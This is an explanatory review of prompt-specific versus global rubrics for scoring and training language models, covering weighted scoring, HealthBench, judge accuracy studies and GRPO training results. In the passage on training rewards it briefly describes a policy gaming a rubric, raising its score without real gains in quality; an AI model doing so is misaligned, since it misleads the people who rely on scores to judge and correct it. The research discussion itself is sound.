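# Prompt-specific and global rubrics for grading model outputs: accuracy, cost and gaming

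## What are prompt-specific and global rubrics, and how do they produce a score?

A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring a piece of work. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays, and AI researchers now use them to score the answers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Rubrics are most useful for questions that have no single checkable answer. A program can check a sum against the right number, but it can't check medical advice this way, because good advice can be worded in many ways and an answer can go wrong in many places. A rubric lets a grader make a series of small judgments about the advice instead of one large one.

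Each entry in the list is a criterion, a requirement that an answer usually either meets or fails. Many criteria have a weight, a number that sets how much they count toward the total. The judge decides which criteria an answer meets. The judge can be a physician or a teacher, but in most AI work it is another language model. When researchers use the scores to train a model, they call that model the policy. The prompt is the question or request given to a model, and a reference answer is a trusted answer to that prompt, which helps in writing or checking the rubric.

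A prompt-specific rubric is used for only one prompt. Papers also call it instance-specific, query-specific or case-specific. A global rubric, also called generic, general or predefined, is one fixed list of criteria used for every prompt. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) gives "include guidance on acetaminophen dosage for the user's weight of 50kg" as an example of a prompt-specific criterion and "include all relevant clinical facts" as its general-purpose counterpart.

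Both forms are older than language models. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, traces the idea to educational measurement, where a teacher may keep a generic rubric for any essay or write a task-specific one for a single assignment. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) use task-specific rubrics from college chemistry to test the judge in *Autorubric*, their software framework for rubric grading. The test uses a held-out part of a collection of 1,240 student answers to four exam questions, each of which has its own list of six to eight yes-or-no criteria. A well-known early case of fixed criteria in AI is Constitutional AI, published in 2022, in which Anthropic used a set list of written principles to guide a model's training. Chen and colleagues place it among the first efforts to make tacit notions of quality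 explicit.

### Two meanings of granularity

A global rubric applies to every prompt, a prompt-specific rubric applies to one, and a group-level rubric applies to all prompts of one kind, such as requests to interpret a lab result. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health assistants for patients, applies the same six global rubrics to every conversation, including purely administrative ones, because even those can hide a clinical risk. For prompt-specific rubrics, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical prompts and about as many science prompts.

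Rubrics often mix prompt-specific and global criteria. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 2,500 Chinese medical cases, has 30 criteria per case. The paper describes them as case-specific, but by its own count only about 42% of the criteria are unique to a single case. The rest recur, some in a handful of cases and some across much of the benchmark.

So far "granularity" has meant how many prompts share a rubric, but writers also use the word for how finely each criterion is divided. Chen and colleagues distinguish three levels in this second sense: a holistic rubric gives a single overall judgment, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions of quality separately, and an atomic rubric reduces each criterion to a minimal yes-or-no statement. The two senses are easy to confuse because global criteria tend to be broad and prompt-specific ones narrow. But all four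 combinations exist, as these paraphrased criteria from Gunjal and colleagues and from Zheng and colleagues show.

| | Broad criterion | Fine criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Suited to many prompts | Contains correct information, without factual errors | Avoids absolute terms such as "cure" or "miracle drug" |
| Tied to one prompt | Analyses the chemical properties of boric acid and the two solvents | Recommends about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours |

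Gunjal and colleagues compared their prompt-specific rubrics, which averaged 7.5 criteria and mostly used unequal weights, with a global list of four broad, equally weighted criteria. Any difference in results could come from whether the criteria were shared across prompts, how broad each one was, how many there were or how they were weighted. The comparison alone can't separate these effects.

### From verdicts to a score

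The usual score is a weighted fraction:

**score = (sum of the weights of all criteria the answer meets) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)**

Dividing by the sum of the positive weights gives a perfect answer a score of 1 whether its rubric has five criteria or thirty, which makes scores on different prompts roughly comparable. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, so an answer that meets the criterion "recommends a double dose", weighted −8, loses eight points. Penalties can push the fraction below zero, so Rao and Callison-Burch set negative scores to 0, which keeps every score between 0 and 1. If a rubric has only penalties, they start the score at 1 and subtract from it.

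An author can often write the same requirement as either a penalty or a positive criterion. For example, "recommends a double dose" at −8 points can become "avoids recommending a double dose" at +8. The positive version is an absence-based criterion, which an answer meets by leaving something out. Most criteria are presence-based, which means an answer meets them by including something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. The wording affects how the score is calculated, because only positive criteria add to the denominator.

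Besides yes-or-no verdicts, Rao and Callison-Burch allow ordered levels, such as a five-point scale, and unordered categories. Each level or category has a value between 0 and 1, which replaces "met" or "not met". Their framework sends each criterion to the judge in a separate request to avoid the halo effect, in which a good impression on one point influences the verdict on the next. This requires more calls than grading all the criteria together.

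A judge can also score an answer without a formula, by reading it alongside the whole rubric and returning one overall rating. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, in contrast to the explicit aggregation of the weighted sum. In their version, the judge sees each criterion with a label (Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall) and gives a rating from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. Nobody has to tune weights by hand, and in their experiments this version trained the stronger model overall. However, a rating of 6 doesn't show which criteria the answer failed or how heavily the judge counted each failure. Gunjal and colleagues also ran a separate baseline in which the judge rated answers without seeing a rubric.

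Training uses the score as a reward. Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce whatever earned a high reward, and the algorithm is usually GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The policy writes several answers to one prompt (16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues), and the judge scores each of them. GRPO then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *Two Birds with One Stone* (2026) both describe. It reinforces the answers that come out positive, so an answer that scores 0.41 is reinforced in a group averaging 0.30 but discouraged in a group averaging 0.60. If all the answers score alike, the policy learns nothing from the rewards on that prompt. For the same reason, a criterion stops being useful at saturation, when nearly all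 answers meet it and it no longer separates good answers from bad ones. Because the policy learns to raise the score regardless of what the score measures, it may game the rubric, which means raising the score without a matching gain in the quality it stands for.

### A worked example

Gunjal and colleagues print one of their medical prompts in full, along with its rubric. A 50-year-old man weighing 65 kg has severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate, which neutralises acid, he should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula multiplies the base deficit (here 40) by body weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer is to start with only about 150 mEq, because rapid correction carries its own risks.

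Suppose an answer cites the man's weight and blood values, notes that a base deficit of −40 means severe acidosis and calls for caution, applies the formula correctly, and then advises giving all 780 mEq over four hours. It doesn't mention the danger of correcting too fast. The criteria below paraphrase the published rubric, but the verdicts are illustrative.

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
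| Identifies and applies the formula | 5 | met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | not met |
| Explains why the first dose should be only a partial correction | 4 | not met |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, before noting the safer dose | 3 | not met |
| Reads the base deficit as severe acidosis that needs caution | 2 | met |
| Uses the patient's weight, pH, PCO2 and bicarbonate values | 3 | met |
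| Pitfall: no mention of the risks of overcorrection with the full dose | −1 | triggered |

The positive weights add up to 22. The answer earns 5 + 2 + 3 = 10 points and loses 1 for the pitfall, so it scores 9/22, or about 0.41.

That score depends partly on how lenient the judge is. The criterion about showing the steps contains two requirements, the working and the safer dose, and the answer satisfies only the working. A lenient judge might still give all three points, which would raise the score to 12/22, or about 0.55. Splitting the criterion in two would remove that choice. The formula and weights also matter a little. The formula printed by Gunjal and colleagues divides by the sum of all weights, including penalties, which makes the score 9/21, or 0.43. In training they used weights of 1.0 for an Essential criterion, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional, and 0.9 for a Pitfall, which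 they reworded as something to avoid. With those weights, the invented answer would earn 2.0 of 5.3 points, or 0.38.

More seriously, an answer that recommends five times the reference dose still gets two-fifths of the points, because a weighted sum lets sound arithmetic offset a dangerous recommendation. Some designers add rules that override the sum. In *PatientAgentBench*, each rubric has explicit failure conditions, and a conversation that triggers one gets the lowest mark on that rubric regardless of its other merits. Zheng and colleagues give no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria, and graded credit to one that meets 10 or more. They chose 10 because physicians who wrote their own answers to a sample of the cases met 10.19 criteria on average. This threshold guards against answers that cover too little, but it would not catch a single lethal recommendation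 in an otherwise full answer. Zheng and colleagues leave explicit penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

The same invented answer can also be graded with a global rubric of three lines, each worth one point: the answer is correct, clear and concise. It is clear and concise, so it earns those two points. Its formula and multiplication are right, and the rubric contains nothing about partial correction. A judge who knows that doctors begin with a fraction of the calculated amount will mark the answer wrong and give it 2/3. A judge who doesn't know this, or who checks only the arithmetic, will give it 3/3.

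Scores from different rubrics have no common scale, so the gap between 0.41 and 0.67 doesn't show that the global rubric is lenient. A better test is to compare the first answer with a second answer to the same prompt, one that recommends 150 mEq and explains why. On the prompt-specific rubric, the second answer can score 22/22, compared with 9/22 for the first. On the global rubric, the judge that missed the dosing problem gives both answers 3/3. If the policy wrote both, GRPO training on these global scores would not favor the safe one.

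The acetaminophen example shows this too. Skalnes and colleagues observe that the general criterion works only if the judge already has the clinical knowledge, while the prompt-specific criterion states what to look for. The medical knowledge in the prompt-specific criterion came from the reference answer, which was given to the model that wrote the rubric (OpenAI's GPT-4o). If the reference answer had recommended the wrong dose, the judge would have enforced that dose just as strictly.

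Shared criteria also seem to be easier to satisfy, at least in medicine. Zheng and colleagues found that answers from 11 models met 60.2% of a small set of recurring criteria on communication, disclaimers and safety compliance, but only 38.8% of the criteria on the clinical content of the particular case. The gap appeared in every model, and it may exist partly because clinical content is harder to get right.

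### HealthBench

Many of the experiments on rubrics use HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations between a user and a model, each ending with a user message that the model being tested must answer. According to Zheng and colleagues' comparison, 262 physicians wrote the rubrics, which contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. The conversations were largely generated by language models. Gunjal and colleagues tested their trained models on HealthBench and, in some experiments, also took training prompts from it.

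According to *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), each HealthBench conversation falls under one of seven themes: emergency referrals, seeking missing context, global health, tasks with health data, fitting the language to the user's expertise, responding under uncertainty, and depth of response. Each criterion belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality, and instruction following. Two subsets appear often in the literature. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 conversations that are especially difficult for models, and HealthBench Consensus has the 3,671 conversations that include at least one positively weighted consensus criterion.

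HealthBench mixes prompt-specific criteria with 34 consensus criteria, each of which several conversations share. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) graded Google's AI-written search summaries on 3,474 HealthBench questions. The rubrics for those questions contained 35,028 criteria written for a particular conversation and 6,152 instances of shared ones. About 15% were therefore shared, or fewer than two in a typical rubric of twelve.

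Criterion weights run from −10 to 10. Agnoli and colleagues quote one criterion worth 7 points, for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and one worth −8, for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. About 30% of the criteria in their sample describe content to avoid. A penalty can outweigh the points an answer earns. Ravichandran and colleagues show part of a rubric for a doctor whose haemophilia patient is bleeding and losing blood pressure. An answer earns 10 points for telling the doctor in the first sentence or two to call for help, and loses 10 for failing to direct the doctor to emergency help at all. Fluid resuscitation is worth 7 points, and specific dosing of the clotting factor is worth 8. An answer that mentions only the fluids earns 7 and loses 10, so it scores −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12.

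Researchers handle negative scores like that −0.12 differently. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the HealthBench protocol keeps the negative score, weights every conversation equally in the average, and clips only the average to the range from 0 to 1. Ravichandran and colleagues raise each negative score to zero before averaging. Their method never gives a lower result and sometimes gives a higher one, so HealthBench scores from different papers are not always comparable.

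The benchmark's standard judge is GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, which marks each criterion as met or not met. Agnoli and colleagues re-ran the check on its reliability using a sample of 3,000 answers that physicians had already graded. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, slightly above the 0.681 that the physicians scored against one another, which is decent evidence that it judges about as well as a second doctor. But the physicians' grades cover only the 34 consensus criteria, so the check provides no direct evidence about the thousands of criteria that belong to a single conversation, which make up most of every score.

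## Does a prompt-specific rubric grade more accurately?

Prompt-specific rubrics usually grade more accurately than global ones, but few experiments test this directly, and the advantage varies a lot by task. A prompt-specific rubric helps most when it gives the judge information it would otherwise lack. If the judge already has that information, from its training or from a reference solution it was given, a global rubric can do just as well.

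Researchers measure a judge's accuracy against verdicts they trust more. Some show the judge pairs of answers in which one is known to be better, and count how often the judge scores that one higher. Others have people mark a set of answers and check how closely the judge's marks follow theirs. All the tests below use existing answers, and none of them train a policy to raise the judge's scores.

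### Picking the better of two answers

*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) compared four levels of granularity on HealthBench questions. The judges were models of several sizes from Alibaba's open Qwen family, and each scored a good answer and a bad answer to the same question. In the first condition, the judge scored each answer without a rubric. In the second, it used HealthBench's five axes, such as accuracy and communication quality, as criteria for every question. The third used 37 more detailed criteria, each shared by many questions, and the fourth used the rubric physicians had written for that one question. Whenever there was a rubric, the judge checked one criterion at a time, and the answer's score was the total for the criteria it met.

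Every judge was most accurate with the rubric specific to the question. Dhole also reports that the 37 shared criteria beat having no rubric, but doesn't claim this for the five broad criteria. The coarser rubrics produced many ties because the judges marked the same criteria as met by both answers.

Some of those ties occur because a short rubric has few possible scores. Five yes-or-no criteria of equal weight allow only six totals, while a dozen criteria with varied weights allow hundreds. A longer rubric can therefore separate two answers more often even if its criteria aren't specific to the question, and Dhole's test doesn't isolate this effect.

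The bigger problem is that Dhole produced the bad answers by having a Qwen model answer each question while trying to satisfy rubrics from other, randomly chosen questions. One HealthBench question comes from a woman in labor at a small rural health post with no surgery unit, who asks what to do if there are complications. Her rubric gives 10 points for telling her that the staff will arrange an urgent transfer, and 8 for describing common complications such as obstructed labor or heavy bleeding. If the random rubric were about antibiotics for a cold, the answer might explain viral infections at length and never mention a transfer. Everything in it could be true and clear, so it could score well on the criteria for accuracy and communication while failing her own rubric almost completely.

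So the test largely measures whether a judge can spot an answer to the wrong question, which prompt-specific criteria are bound to do well. A more typical bad answer would recommend the transfer but get the emergency measures wrong, and it isn't obvious that the same gap would appear. Also, physicians wrote the good answers and a model wrote the bad ones, so a judge could have been reacting to style. Dhole's ordering is believable, but the design probably exaggerates the margin.

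Gunjal and colleagues used more realistic bad answers when they tested how well judges agree with clinicians. They started with 4,203 HealthBench answers that clinicians had approved, and had OpenAI's o3 model write a damaged version of each. The damage could be a subtle medical error, a missing warning or dosage, a muddled explanation or a colder tone. They screened the damaged answers by hand to make sure each was worse but still plausible, and removed prompts reserved for other experiments, which left 3,027 pairs. Judges of several sizes rated every answer from 1 to 10, once with a prompt-specific rubric and once without any rubric. The rubric raised accuracy at every size and helped the smallest judges most, which narrowed their gap with the larger ones.

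The gain in accuracy may be partly circular. A language model wrote these rubrics with a reference answer in view. The obvious reference for a HealthBench question is the clinician-approved answer, which the judge is also supposed to prefer. If that was the reference, the rubric partly described the right choice in advance. Gunjal and colleagues also tried rubrics written without a reference answer. The judge was less accurate with these than with the first set, but still more accurate than with no rubric, so circularity can't explain the whole gain.

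But the baseline in this test was no rubric. Gunjal and colleagues used a global rubric of four broad criteria in their training experiments but didn't include it here. It would have been a useful comparison, because a global criterion can also describe an unclear explanation or a dismissive tone. The test is good evidence that written criteria help a judge, especially a weak one, but it doesn't show how much of the help comes from writing them for each prompt.

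### Matching a teacher's marks

*Rubric Is All You Need* (Pathak, Nakka and colleagues, 2025) gives a closer comparison of global and prompt-specific rubrics, in which language models marked students' Java code from programming courses. The first dataset has 80 answers to one university exam question in object-oriented programming, where students filled in seven missing parts of a program. The second has 150 solutions to 25 practice problems on algorithms, six for each problem: three correct, one wrong, one too slow and one that doesn't compile. Two final-year students agreed on a mark for every answer, using a rubric written for the question.

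The researchers then had several language models vote on the marks, first with a global rubric and then with a question-specific one. Both times, they also gave the models a reference solution. The table gives the Pearson correlation between the models' marks and the human marks, which is 1 when the two rise and fall in perfect proportion.

| Marking method | Exam question | Practice problems |
|---|---|---|
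| Global rubric | 0.904 | 0.562 |
| Question-specific rubric | 0.900 | 0.825 |

The two rubrics were equally good on the exam question, but the question-specific rubric was far better on the practice problems. Pathak and colleagues think this is because of how closely the students' answers resembled the model solution. The exam gave students a template with the methods already laid out, so most answers were similar to the model solution and the judges could grade by comparing them. The practice problems allow several algorithms, and when a student uses a different one from the model solution, the comparison helps the judge little. A rubric that lists the steps of each accepted algorithm gives the judge something to check those answers against.

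This explanation fits the numbers. A reference answer is itself prompt-specific information, so a "global rubric" condition that contains one already includes part of what a prompt-specific rubric offers. Readers should check for this when they compare papers.

However, two features of the experiment favored the question-specific rubric. The human graders had used the same rubric, so a judge using it was following their marking scheme step by step. That suits a judge meant to reproduce a teacher's marks, but the 0.825 overstates how well the judge measures the quality of the code, because it partly reflects people and models using the same list. On the practice problems, GPT-4o also first identified the algorithm the student had used and passed this on to the markers. The global rubric had no such list of algorithms to match against. The advantage on the practice problems is large enough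 that some of it would probably remain in a fairer test, but these data don't show how much.

### Does extra detail help by itself?

Adding detail to a shared rubric mostly doesn't improve grading, although it should if prompt-specific rubrics do better because they are more detailed. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating the Evaluator* on eight datasets of texts that people had already rated, including news summaries, short stories and solutions to reasoning problems. The judge received a bare request to rate quality, the name of a criterion such as "coherence", or the name with a definition and a description of each score.

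For GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, the correlation with human ratings was 0.414 with the bare request, 0.468 with the name, and 0.469 with the full description, so the description added almost nothing. For Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, the figures were 0.256, 0.294 and 0.352, so both the name and the description helped. Phi-3 Medium, from Microsoft, did worse with the full description than with the name alone (0.334 against 0.367). Today's judges are much stronger than these models, but the pattern matches the finding of Gunjal and colleagues that small judges benefit most from a rubric.

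A capable model can already apply a standard criterion such as fluency, so defining it adds no new information. Murugadoss and colleagues saw some of their larger gains on the two collections of stories, where the criteria included less standard qualities such as surprise. Averaged over the judges, the full description raised the correlation from 0.262 to 0.318 on one collection and from 0.273 to 0.340 on the other. A description seems to help when the raters had something in mind that the judge wouldn't otherwise apply.

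This is also why the study provides little evidence against prompt-specific rubrics. All its criteria were shared across prompts and described at varying length. A prompt-specific criterion can give the right dose of sodium bicarbonate for a particular patient, which a definition of "correct" doesn't include. The study does suggest, though, that criteria that only state facts should become less useful as judges come to know more medicine and programming. A criterion that records a choice, such as which steps a teacher decided to give marks for, should remain useful because the judge couldn't guess it from general knowledge.

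*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization RAND, reports worse failures from added detail. The study compared five ways of using a language model to mark open-ended work, on four benchmarks that experts had already marked. The single-rubric method performed best. "Single-rubric" here means that the judge reads the entire rubric in one request, whether or not other prompts share that rubric.

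The report's main result is that this method cut the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points. Those figures compare stronger judges with weaker ones, GPT-4.1 nano and an older model called Prometheus, which used the same single-rubric method. So they measure the benefit of a better judge. The comparisons relevant to rubrics use the same judge and change what it reads.

In one of these, a language model rewrote each benchmark's rubric with more explicit rules, a persona for the judge and worked examples. On HarmBench, where the judge rates how far a model complied with a harmful request, this raised GPT-4.1's average error from about 10% of the scale to 44%. On a set of school essays, which all share a six-point rubric, the error hardly changed (13.4% before, 13.1% after). Splitting the shared rubric into weighted subcriteria raised GPT-4o's error on both benchmarks, from 10.5% to 19.6%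 on HarmBench and from 11.9% to 15.5% on the essays.

These changes added structure and wording to criteria that already worked, but no facts about a particular prompt. In the HarmBench case, they evidently changed what the criteria meant. Dev and colleagues tested five judges from 2024 and 2025 but no reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so newer judges may do better. The evidence so far does not support the idea that a longer or more finely divided rubric is automatically more accurate.

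### How the judge reads each criterion

A rubric is only as accurate as the judge's verdicts on its criteria, and those verdicts depend on how the judge receives the criteria. One of the RAND benchmarks, BioTAQ, uses prompt-specific criteria. Each of its 48 biology questions has its own list of 1 to 22 criteria, and three biologists with doctorates marked the answers. The judges received each list either whole or one criterion per request. The table shows their average error as a percentage of the scale.

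| Judge | Whole list at once | One item at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0 | 14.4 |
| GPT-4o | 13.1 | 14.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5 | 14.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3 | 15.5 |

The two large models did slightly better when given the whole list at once, and the three small ones did better item by item. With only 48 questions, most of these differences are within the margin of error. Haiku's difference is larger than the others, which suggests that a weak judge can grade less accurately when given a long list all at once. Dev and colleagues recommend using the whole rubric by default and trying item-by-item grading with small judges or long lists.

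Pathak and colleagues found a much larger effect in the other direction. On the exam question, when the judge read the whole rubric, its marks correlated at 0.912 with the human marks and were about 3 points too high out of 35. When it saw one criterion per request, the correlation fell to 0.742 and the marks were on average 11.5 points too low, even though the instructions for this method told the judge to mark liberally.

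An example from their exam suggests how it might happen. One part of the question, worth nine marks, was to write a method that reads a list of cricket players from a file. The rubric gives one mark for opening "the specified file". In the printed answer, the student used a fixed file name instead of the one passed to the method, but the human graders still gave the mark. A judge given only this criterion has good grounds to refuse the mark, since the student did not, strictly speaking, open the specified file. If the judge is given all nine steps, it may award the mark as the graders did, because the steps together outline a working method.

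It would be odd to call the strict verdict a misreading, because the criterion's wording doesn't specify any latitude. It was written for people who would know how much to allow. Prompt-specific rubrics have many narrow criteria like this, so they are more exposed to literal reading than a global criterion such as "the code is correct". Grading each criterion in a separate request still stops a good impression on one point from influencing the next, but it also removes the surrounding criteria, which help the judge interpret the one being graded.

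### Good answers that the rubric didn't foresee

The more precisely a criterion describes one right answer, the more likely it is to reject other right answers. The bicarbonate rubric gives 5 points for recommending about 150 mEq over four hours. An answer that proposes a different cautious first dose, with a blood test before any further dose, would lose those points even if a doctor thought it equally safe. A judge using a global rubric could accept both answers if it had enough medical knowledge.

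Pathak and colleagues dealt with this by listing several solutions in each rubric for the practice problems. For example, the rubric for checking whether two words are anagrams has separate marks for counting the letters of both words in one table, for counting them in two tables, and for sorting the letters of each word and comparing the results. Each method can earn all four marks.

A student could instead take the first word letter by letter, cross each letter off a copy of the second word, and check that every letter was there and none are left over. This works but is slower. It uses no table of counts and no sorting, but the prompt that identifies the student's approach requires the exact name of one in the rubric, with no option for "something else". The marker would then compare the code with steps the student never meant to take, and could give it one mark or none. A global rubric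 with the criterion "solves the problem correctly" avoids this difficulty, provided the judge can follow the code.

Listing alternatives reduces the problem but does not remove it. It works best when the rubric's author can foresee most of the reasonable approaches, which is realistic for 25 textbook problems but much harder for medical advice or an essay.

Specific criteria can also conflict. The physician-written rubric for the woman in labor gives 7 points for saying that hydration, walking and "light pressure" may help a prolonged labor. Another criterion in the same rubric takes away 10 points for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. The physicians may have had different kinds of pressure in mind, but a judge could easily apply both criteria to the same sentence, and the answer would lose a net 3 points for including advice that the rubric rewards. Somebody would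 probably notice a mistake like this in a global rubric because it would affect every prompt, but when a rubric is used for only one prompt, averaging the scores across prompts can hide the mistake.

### Comparing scores on different prompts

A judge may rank the answers to each prompt correctly and still give scores that can't be compared across prompts. Dividing each score by the rubric's total weight gives every rubric the same maximum, but doesn't make the rubrics equally hard. One rubric may be filled with points that any sensible answer covers, while another may include details that only a specialist would mention.

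A low rubric score can be badly misleading if it is read like an exam grade, because even physicians can score low. Their answers to 300 HealthBench questions averaged only 0.366 when Dhole's judge graded them with the physicians' rubrics. In *ClinConsensus*, physicians likewise met only about 10 of 30 criteria. A service that accepted only answers above 0.6 would therefore reject the average physician's answer.

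Differences in strictness between rubrics do no harm for many purposes. If two models answer the same prompts and the same judge marks them with the same rubrics, a strict rubric is equally strict for both. The differences cause problems when someone sets one pass mark for all prompts, or concludes that a model is worse at cardiology than at dermatology because its cardiology scores are lower. The cardiology rubrics may be stricter. Scoring human answers on each topic would give a baseline, at some expense.

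A global rubric is better in this respect because its wording stays the same, although its difficulty still varies. "Fully answers all essential parts of the question" is harder to satisfy for a complicated question than for a simple one. A global rubric's scale is also often coarser. Pathak and colleagues had to rescale the global rubric's marks, which ran from 0 to 4, to match the human marks on each part of the exam. For the nine-mark file-reading method, a 3 becomes 6.75 and a 4 becomes 9. The graders gave 8 out of 9 to the student who typed in the file name, but a single judge using the global rubric could not have given that mark.

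## Does training on prompt-specific rubrics produce a better model?

Training on prompt-specific rubrics usually produces a better model, but mostly by a small margin, and two experiments got conflicting results on HealthBench. Rubric quality also matters a lot. Training on poor prompt-specific rubrics can produce a worse model than training on a handful of generic criteria.

The grading results don't show which kind of rubric trains a better model, because training uses the scores differently. Uneven strictness across prompts does little harm in GRPO, which compares answers only within a prompt, but if all the answers to a prompt tie, the policy learns nothing from them. What a policy learns on one prompt also affects its answers to others, so a global rubric that misses the details of each prompt might still teach it to write good answers in general.

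A direct test is to train the same policy twice with the same prompts and judge, changing only the rubric. The five experiments below are attempts at this, but each also changes something besides the rubric's specificity.

### A global list that did worse

Gunjal and colleagues ran the earliest of the five. Their policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small base model not yet trained to follow instructions, and the judge was GPT-4o-mini. They trained the policy for 300 steps on their medical prompts and, separately, on their science prompts. In the global run, the judge graded every answer on the same four criteria: it had to be free of factual errors, answer every essential part of the question in enough detail, avoid padding, and be practically useful to the person asking. The matching run used prompt-specific rubrics with the same kind of weighted sum.

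The run with the global rubric did worse, though Gunjal and colleagues show this only in a chart without exact figures. They think generic criteria miss both what a prompt requires and the mistakes people usually make on it. The paper's headline gains, up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, are relative to a baseline that used a judge with no rubric, so they don't measure the advantage over a global rubric.

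The two kinds of rubric differed in more than specificity, including in their weighting and number of criteria. To help separate these effects, the researchers did further runs, training on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and testing on 1,000 others. Removing the importance labels from the rubrics changed the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, so unequal weights probably weren't the advantage. Keeping only the Essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so having more criteria may have helped.

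The facts that the rubrics took from a reference answer also seem to matter. The next table gives HealthBench scores for four more policies, which differ in whether the judge had a rubric and whether a reference answer was used.

| | No rubric | Prompt-specific rubric |
|---|---|---|
| No reference answer | 23.9% | 32.0% |
| With reference answer | 31.7% | 35.9% |

In the bottom row, the judge without a rubric read the reference answer directly, while the judge with a rubric got its contents through the criteria. Showing the judge a reference answer, without any rubric, produced about two-thirds of the total gain. A global rubric combined with a reference answer would therefore be a much stronger baseline than the four criteria alone, but the experiment didn't test that combination.

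### One large gain and one large loss

*ARES* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a smaller and newer base model, on about 100,000 questions in ten domains, from medicine to travel. A language model used web documents to write each question, its reference answer and a rubric of about 11 criteria. Qwen3-32B was the judge. The global run replaced those rubrics with a fixed list of criteria such as accuracy, completeness and clarity, and in another run the judge rated each answer without a rubric.

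| Benchmark | What it tests | No rubric | Global | Prompt-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 47.56 | 49.00 | 49.36 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 85.97 | 86.05 | 86.96 |
| HumanEval+ | Programming | 33.54 | 34.76 | 34.76 |
| MBPP+ | Programming | 62.16 | 61.90 | 63.16 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 44.43 | 45.97 | 41.45 |
| WritingBench | Writing | 38.84 | 39.19 | 38.24 |
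| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 34.20 | 45.66 | 54.88 |
| **Average** | | **49.53** | **51.79** | **52.69** |

Prompt-specific rubrics have the best average, but their lead depends on IFEval. Without it, the global rubric leads by 52.81 to 52.32 across the remaining six benchmarks. If HealthBench is left out instead, the prompt-specific rubrics lead by 54.56 to 52.76. The average therefore mostly reflects which benchmarks are included.

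Only the gaps on HealthBench and IFEval are clearly larger than the margin of error. The 95% intervals overlap on the other five benchmarks, including WritingBench, and on the overall average. The intervals account for variation from the choice of test questions, but not for variation from retraining each policy.

IFEval tests requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. Li and colleagues argue that these requirements differ from prompt to prompt, so fixed criteria like clarity can't express them. That is true of the benchmark, but it may not explain why the policy improved. The training questions were mostly about knowledge, and the model that wrote the rubrics had instructions to check ideas rather than exact wording, unless the task was about format. The policy therefore probably got little practice at counting words. Perhaps grading against detailed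 lists taught it to attend to every requirement in a prompt.

A vague reward may also damage instruction following. The policy trained without a rubric scored 34.20 on IFEval, below the 39.39 that the same base model reached after training only on more of the source documents. A policy rewarded for resembling the reference answer scored only 10.54.

### When the prompt-specific rubrics are well made

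Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *APTER*, got the opposite result on HealthBench. They trained Qwen3-8B, which, unlike the base models above, had already learned to follow instructions. They used 5,000 competition mathematics problems and, in separate training, 4,865 medical questions. Qwen3.7-Plus was the judge for mathematics and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for medicine. The global rubric had five equally weighted criteria: computational accuracy, logical coherence, completeness in splitting a problem into cases, handling of constraints on variables, and coverage of key steps.

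The prompt-specific rubrics started from a list of reusable criteria that experts had written for each field. For each question, language models chose the relevant criteria, rewrote them to fit the question, and then checked and edited the result. The experiment also included the unedited drafts and prompt-specific rubrics from existing datasets, which were made without the experts' list.

| Reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench | HealthBench |
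|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer only | 89.16 | 37.75 | 58.65 | – |
| Five generic criteria | 87.62 | 39.31 | 57.75 | 47.84 |
| Prompt-specific, existing datasets | 89.74 | 32.98 | 57.64 | 47.27 |
| Prompt-specific, experts' list, unedited | 86.92 | 36.67 | 56.10 | 48.18 |
| Prompt-specific, experts' list, edited | 90.92 | 41.63 | 58.97 | 50.54 |

The edited rubrics beat the generic criteria on every benchmark, by 1.2 to 3.3 points. In mathematics they had only about four criteria per question, fewer than the generic list, so a longer checklist can't explain their lead.

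The other two sets of prompt-specific rubrics did much less well. Those from existing datasets did worse than the generic criteria on three of the four benchmarks, by more than six points on AIME 2024. The unedited drafts did worse than the generic criteria on all three mathematics benchmarks and better by only 0.34 on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues rightly present these results as evidence for the experts' list and for the editing. The comparison with the generic criteria also shows that writing a rubric for each prompt isn't enough to produce a better model.

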